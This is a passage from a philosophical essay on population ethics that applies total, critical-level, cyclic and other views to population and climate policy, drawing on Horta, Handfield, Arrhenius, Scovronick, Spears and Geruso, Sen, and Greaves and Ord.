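Horta argues that giving up transitivity doesn't make these choices any easier. Suppose you must have one of the hundred pains on the spectrum from two years of torture to an enormously long hangnail. If you care only about duration, you should choose the torture, and if you care only about intensity, the hangnail. Multiplying intensity by duration also favours the torture. You could instead limit how intense or how long a pain may be, and choose one in the middle. That pain must then be better than both its neighbours, but the reasons for preferring it to the longer one seem equally good reasons for preferring the shorter one to it.

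You could also choose the pain that you most strongly prefer to the next one round the circle. This is probably the hangnail, since the next one is torture. But if "better than" is not transitive, Horta sees no reason to place the torture and the hangnail next to each other. The last resort is simply to declare that some pain is special. Someone who accepts transitivity can adopt any of these solutions. The only extra option for opponents of transitivity is to say that there is no fact about which pain is best, and Horta thinks this gives up on the problem. He therefore concludes in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* that spectrum cases are a weaker challenge to transitivity than they seem.

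Temkin largely agrees that rejecting transitivity won't help us choose, but replies that this doesn't make transitivity true, and that some questions may not have the answers we hoped for. He is right about that, although Horta's argument still removes one attraction of his view. Someone who accepts every step that looks like an improvement keeps all the comparisons but still doesn't know what to choose, while keeping transitivity means rejecting one of those steps but allows us to pick a best option.

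### Handfield's reluctant trader

Handfield tries to describe what a reasonable person would do. He imagines a subject, S, who faces twelve pains, running from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to many years of a mosquito bite. S usually agrees to swap a longer pain for a shorter and slightly worse one, but also prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. At two points, however, S won't trade in either direction, even for a small bonus. One is between many years of migraine and a shorter, but still very long, period of flu. When S chooses from all twelve, two options stand out, and S picks one of them without much conviction.

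This behaviour doesn't look irrational, and it fits a transitive ranking in which two neighbouring pairs are unranked. The two gaps break the circle into two chains, and the best pain in each chain is one of the options that S finds hard to choose between. S's reluctance to trade also helps S avoid ending up worse off. Someone who freely swapped unranked options could trade one pain for a second that was unranked against it, then trade the second for a third that was unranked against the second but worse than the first. The economist Michael Mandler has shown that in many situations people can avoid such losses by giving up what they have only for something better.

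Handfield admits he can't prove S is more reasonable than someone who follows Temkin, or say exactly where the gaps should be. He argues only that incomplete rankings are a less drastic departure from ordinary thinking than circular ones. Handfield and Rabinowicz later set out the drawbacks of keeping transitivity this way in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*.

Handfield defers population cases, where S's caution is harder to defend. To keep A better than Z, a planner like S would have to treat A* as unranked against both. The planner would then never choose Z when A was available, which many people would welcome. But a planner who held A* would also refuse to exchange it for Z, even though the exchange would triple the welfare of 99,000 people and raise total welfare by half. The planner would also refuse to trade A for A* or A* for A, and so would keep whichever of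 the two came first.

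## What each position implies for population policy

Governments influence population indirectly, since schools, taxes, housing and health care affect how many children people have and how well those children live. Suppose a government is comparing three long-run plans that match A, A* and Z. Each person in the example now stands for 10,000. Plan A leads to 10 million people at welfare 100. Plan A* leads to the same 10 million at 101 and another 990 million at 1, and plan Z leads to a billion people at 3. No plan forces anyone to have children or to go without them, and the government may choose any plan unless another available plan is better.

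| Position | A or A* | A* or Z | A or Z | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | A* | Z | Z | Z |
| Critical level of 5 | A | Z | A | A |
| Critical range from 0 to 10 | Either | Z | Either | A or Z |
| Theory alpha | A | Z | A | A |
| Cyclic ranking | A* | Z | A | Each is worse than another |

All five positions favour Z over A*, so they disagree only about how A compares with the other two. The critical-level view favours A because it counts each life at 3 as a loss, and Theory alpha favours A because it never ranks a larger population above a smaller one. If everyone in plan Z lived at 6, the critical-level view would favour Z instead, but Theory alpha would still favour A.

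### How the list of options affects the advice

On the total and critical-level views, each plan has one score, so adding or removing a plan never changes how the others compare. But if every member of a parliament accepts the same cyclic ranking, and parliament votes on two plans at a time, keeping the winner, the order of the votes can determine which plan is adopted.

| First vote | Second vote | Plan adopted |
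|---|---|---|
| A against A* | A* against Z | Z |
| A* against Z | Z against A | A |
| A against Z | A against A* | A* |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, so Stewart's warning about manipulation would apply even though the members agree about everything. If parliament kept reopening the question and each change of plan cost something, it could also be money-pumped.

With a critical range, the order in which plans are compared does no harm as long as parliament keeps every permissible plan under consideration. But suppose parliament first compares A with Z, finds them unranked, and drops Z to save time. If it then compares A with A*, finds them unranked too, and adopts A*, it has chosen a plan that is definitely worse than Z.

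Theory alpha has a similar weakness if we replace A* with A+, in which the first 10 million people stay at 100. When only A and A+ are available, the government may choose either. If Z is also available, it must choose A. So a minister can block A+ by proposing Z, even if nobody intends to carry Z out.

Frick's view supports the same policy, on the grounds that leaving 990 million people at 1 is unfair if the government could have raised them to 3. That has some appeal as a policy principle. But whether Z is available may depend on whether the government is able and willing to collect the necessary taxes, which is partly its own choice. A government that had made redistribution impossible would then face a weaker objection to A+ than one that had kept it possible.

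Adding an option can also shift a view's recommendation towards Z. The forum post *Repugnance and replacement* points out that many views, including some person-affecting ones, endorse the Repugnant Conclusion when there are three options and one is a benign addition like A+.

### Whether climate policy depends on population ethics

Few real policies would multiply a population by a hundred or leave nearly everyone with a life barely worth living. Even so, Broome has argued that we can't work out how to respond to climate change without a population axiology. A climate catastrophe might greatly reduce the number of people who ever live, and we don't know how bad that loss would be.

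Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, doubt that the problem is so serious. The simpler of their two replies is that axiologies which disagree in theory may still favour the same policy. For example, cutting emissions by 90 percent might be much worse than cutting them by 100 percent on the total view, but only slightly worse on the average view. If both views rank 100 percent first, the government doesn't need to know which is right, or even how to compare their scales.

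A more realistic example is a programme to improve the education and social status of young women in developing countries. The women live better lives, and some choose to have fewer children. Economic growth and reduced climate damage make later generations better off, and a safer climate allows more people to live in the long run. Invented figures show when the total and average views agree about such a programme.

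| | This century | Later centuries | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10 billion at 50 | 40 billion at 60 | 2,900 billion | 58 |
| Programme, with more people later | 9 billion at 55 | 42 billion at 65 | 3,225 billion | about 63.2 |
| Programme, with smaller gains and no extra people later | 9 billion at 51 | 40 billion at 61 | 2,899 billion | about 59.2 |

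In the second row, the total and the average both rise, so both views support the programme. In the third row, the average rises but the total falls slightly, so only the average view supports it. Whether the two views agree therefore depends on the programme's effects, which Arrhenius and colleagues assume for the sake of the example. They say that, given those effects, every plausible axiology in the literature would support the programme. Theory alpha would not, because the programme in the second row leads to a larger population. This is probably a better reason to doubt Theory alpha than to doubt the programme.

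Arrhenius and colleagues also point out limits to this reply. A real list of climate policies may not contain one that every theory ranks first. A politician who must compromise to pass a health bill needs to know how much worse 95 percent is than 100 percent, and the theories can disagree about that even when they agree on the best policy. Animals may be another exception. If conditions change, the number of animals in a species may change much more than their average welfare, so the total and average views could give very different advice.

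### Principles for populations of realistic size

The other reply is that the impossibility theorems rely on principles that apply to populations of any size, while no government will ever affect more than some enormous finite number of people. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe, as a possible limit. We could restrict principles such as Mere Addition to populations below that limit.

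A complete ranking can satisfy restricted versions of the principles in one of Arrhenius's theorems and still avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion. One such ranking scores each population by its average welfare times its size, with size capped at 10 billion. It matches the total view for populations up to 10 billion. Ten billion people at welfare 100 score 1,000 billion, while a population at welfare 3 can never score more than 30 billion. The first population is therefore better than any number of lives at 3, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false on this ranking.

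But this ranking still favours plan Z over plan A, by 3 billion to 1 billion. Someone who dislikes plan Z is unlikely to be reassured that the ranking would change for a population a thousand times as large as A. Arrhenius and colleagues recognise this problem and consider a limit of 10⁵⁸ people, Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives the energy in the universe could support. If an excellent life is a hundred times as good as one barely worth living, the restricted total view still prefers some population of lives barely worth living, within the limit, to any population of up to 10⁵⁶ excellent lives. Someone might also prove new impossibility theorems for restricted principles, though nobody had done so when Arrhenius and colleagues wrote.

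Whether the reply works depends on what we find repugnant. A limit solves the problem if we object only to the claim that *every* excellent population is worse than some population of poor lives, but not if we object, as Parfit did, to losing the best things in life in exchange for greater numbers. The reply is also no help to people who lean towards the average view, since accepting it means following the total view in every realistic case.

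In an appendix, Arrhenius and colleagues argue that anyone who finds the limit arbitrary has a new reason to accept the total view. They claim that if the weight given to population size must be a perfectly smooth function, a function that matches the total view below the limit must match it everywhere. This is a mathematical mistake, because a function can have continuous derivatives of every order, follow a straight line up to some point and then gradually level off. The argument would work only if the function's values over any interval determined its values everywhere, and it is hard to see why a theory of value should meet that much stronger condition.

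### What a climate model found

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, measured how much the choice of theory matters in DICE, an influential model of the climate and the economy. The model weighs the cost of cutting emissions now against the damage that warming does later, and finds the carbon price that produces the highest value. Scovronick and colleagues ran it with two ways of calculating value:

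- **Total objective:** d₁N₁u₁ + d₂N₂u₂ + …
- **Average objective:** d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + …

Here N is the number of people alive in a period and u is the welfare of someone with average consumption. The discount factor d gives less weight to later periods, at a rate of 1.5 percent a year. Scovronick and colleagues took their population figures from the United Nations' low, medium and high projections, which they extended beyond 2100, and from an even lower scenario.

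With the total objective, the best carbon price for 2025 was 85 percent higher under the high population projection than under the low one, but with the average objective it was only 5 percent higher. In the model, a larger population produces more emissions, which matters on both objectives but takes decades to build up. It also means that warming harms more people, which affects the total objective immediately. With the total objective, the difference between the two projections mattered about as much as changing the discount rate from 0.1 to 1.5 percent, a choice economists have debated for years.

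Under both objectives, a larger future population justifies a higher carbon price and a lower peak temperature. But the size of the price increase depends on the objective, and the first reply can't remove this kind of disagreement.

However, the gap between 85 and 5 percent is weaker evidence about the average view than it seems, because it depends on how the average objective is calculated. That objective averages welfare within each period and then adds the averages together, so a person counts for less in a period with more people. An average over everyone who ever lives would, without discounting, recommend the same carbon price as the total view, because the population in each run is the same whatever the price. Scovronick and colleagues also mention a version that divides discounted total welfare by discounted population. For a given population projection, it would recommend the same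 prices as the total objective.

Population ethics matters more directly when policy changes the population itself. Scovronick and colleagues estimate that moving from the medium to the low population projection would reduce the cost of cutting emissions by billions of dollars a year. The savings come soon under the total objective and much later under the average one. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2017), they could be enough to pay for the human development programmes that might bring the change about. But on the total view, we also have to subtract the value of the good lives that nobody would live, and Scovronick and colleagues found that whether a smaller population is better overall depends on which objective we use.

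### Falling birth rates

Many economists now worry more about population decline than about growth, which most of these arguments treat as the problem. Karpf gives the figures in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*. The world's population is more than 8 billion and will probably reach about 10 billion in the next five or so decades before it starts to shrink. If the whole world stayed at the United States' birth rate of 1.6 children per couple, each generation would be at least a fifth smaller than the one before, and a population of 10 billion would fall to about 1.1 billion after ten generations.

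In *After the Spike*, the economists Spears and Geruso (2025) argue that we should try to prevent long-run population decline. In a review, Morris quotes their three main claims: that long-run decline is the most likely future, that a stable population would be better overall, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve one. The philosopher Chappell (2025) thinks disagreement about the book depends on whether people on average benefit or harm others, and whether human lives have value in themselves. The first question is empirical and the second is ethical, so we can sort the book's claims by whether they require an answer to the ethical question.

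| Claim | Does it depend on the value of added lives? |
|---|---|
| The world's population will probably peak and then shrink | No, this is a forecast |
| The decline will come too late to help with climate change | No, this is about timing |
| With fewer people, progress will slow and living standards will suffer | No, this is about how well people live |
| More good lives make the world better, other things being equal | Yes |
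| A stable population would be better overall than a shrinking one | Only if living standards don't settle the matter |

Chappell finds the argument about timing decisive. The world needs to stop adding greenhouse gases within a few decades, and the population won't fall much before then. Once net emissions reach zero, extra people add nothing to them. The climate model gives this argument some support. With the average objective, which leaves out the number of people harmed, the choice of population projection barely changed the 2025 carbon price.

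The claim about living standards is harder to test. Spears and Geruso argue that people produce ideas that everyone else can use, so a larger population makes each person better off. If they are right, a stable population is both larger and happier than a shrinking one, and the total and average views agree that it is better. If they are wrong, the theories may come apart. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion people at 60 and one billion at 70:

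- The total view, a critical level of 5 and a critical range from 0 to 10 all favour the larger population.
- The average view and Theory alpha favour the smaller one.
- A critical range from 0 to 80 leaves the two unranked.

A person can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still agree with Spears and Geruso. On a critical-level view with a low critical level, for example, adding people at a welfare level of 60 is not objectionable. Their opponents on this point are people who care about average welfare and people who think that adding even a very good life is neutral.

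Spears and Geruso ask those people to imagine that half of everyone they know and love had never existed. Nobody would miss them, but the world would surely have lost something. The example is moving but has the same weakness as Huemer's story about Sally. We love these people because they exist, which may explain our reaction better than a belief that more good lives are always an improvement. A larger population also contains more people whose lives are full of suffering, so anyone who gives suffering special weight needs to know more than average well-being before agreeing that a larger population is better.

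### Sen on fertility and coercion

Sen approached population policy without ranking populations of different sizes. In *Fertility and Coercion* (1996), he treats forcing people to have fewer children as a violation of their reproductive rights, which only dire consequences could justify. He argues that the disasters Thomas Malthus and Paul Ehrlich predicted had not happened, and that educating women and giving them economic independence had reduced birth rates more successfully than force.

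Sen (1997), in *Population policy*, supports this by comparing India with China, and some regions of India with others. Birth rates tend to fall when young women have more power over family decisions, for example through literacy or paid work. Sen calls this the "cooperative" route and finds it more secure than coercion and often much faster. Truthdig's *Women's Progress — Not the One-Child Policy — Is What Cut Births in China* reports that, after China ended its one-child policy, he argued that women's schooling and jobs had reduced births more than the policy had.

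Sen's moral argument against coercion therefore doesn't depend on his practical one. Coercion would have violated people's rights even if it had lowered birth rates faster. This distinction matters more now that many governments want birth rates to rise. If education and work lead women to have fewer children, expanding women's freedom no longer serves the government's aim. That makes the practical argument much weaker, but the moral argument is just as strong. Spears and Geruso accept this. They want to stabilise the population by making parenthood easier and sharing the work of care more fairly, without returning to older inequalities between men and women.

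No ranking of populations by itself permits coercion to raise or lower birth rates. Most moral theories limit what a government may do to reach a better outcome, and the rankings apply only when other things are equal. Other things are not equal if one government reaches Z through people's free choices and another reaches it by banning contraception, even though the two populations may have the same size and welfare levels. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters could still favour coercion if it led to a better population, but that conclusion depends on the further claim that rights have no independent weight, which is not part of the total view.

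A total utilitarian might invoke Sen's exception for dire consequences by saying that losing billions of future lives is as dire as anything could be. Sen's approach doesn't determine how bad that loss is, so it can't completely replace a population axiology. But even a government that considered the loss terrible would have to show that coercion would prevent it and that nothing less harmful would. Sen's evidence suggests that this is hard to show.

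### Acting without knowing which position is right

A government may have to act before philosophers settle any of this. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) examine the idea that we should treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply the value that each theory gives it by our confidence in that theory and add the results. The best option has the highest total, called its expected moral value. Greaves and Ord prefer this to following whichever theory seems most likely. If that theory has only a 10 percent chance of being right, following it could mean choosing an option that we are 90 percent sure is much worse.

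Suppose we are 99 percent confident in the average view and 1 percent confident in the total view. With the original figures, Z's average is 97 points lower than A's, and its total is 200,000 points higher. Z's expected value is therefore higher by 0.01 × 200,000 − 0.99 × 97, or about 1,904.

This calculation assumes that a point of average welfare is worth the same as a point of total welfare, but nothing in the two theories supports this. If a point of average welfare is worth a hundred times as much, A is ahead by about 7,603. But the government's plans involve 10,000 times as many people. The difference in total welfare is then 2 billion, while the difference in average welfare is still 97, so Z is ahead by nearly 20 million.

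As populations grow, the stakes keep rising under the total view but not under many of its rivals, so any confidence in the total view above zero is eventually enough for it to determine the outcome. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering". They find the same pattern for adding one person to a large population, risking human extinction and settling other planets, and rough calculations suggest that it could affect real decisions. They also accept that the method leads to versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, and have some sympathy with readers who would count that against it.

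Critical-level views are an exception, because large populations raise the stakes as much on these views as on the total view. Splitting our confidence equally between the total view and a critical level of 10 gives the same result as a critical level of 5, which favours A. A is better than Z whenever the average critical level, weighted by our confidence, is above about 2.02. Someone who is 80 percent confident in the total view and 20 percent confident in a critical level of 10 should therefore choose Z, but at 79 and 21 percent they should choose A. Greaves and Ord doubt that including critical-level views would make much practical difference, but it can when the added lives are as poor as those in Z.

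They leave out theories with incomplete or cyclic rankings, including Temkin's, so their analysis omits three of the five positions in the government's table. They admit that this is a serious restriction, since we should probably have some confidence in such theories, but say they have very little idea how to include them all.

No set of values fits a cyclic ranking, so we could try giving the cyclic view a value for each comparison instead. Suppose it values every step round the circle as an improvement of a million points, and we combine it with the total view using the original figures. Both theories prefer A* to A and Z to A*, so they disagree only about A and Z. If we are 10 percent confident in the cyclic view, Z beats A by 80,000 points and is the best of the three. If we are 20 percent confident, A beats Z by 40,000 and the combined ranking is also cyclic. We would then have no best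 option, despite being 80 percent confident in a theory that ranks Z first.
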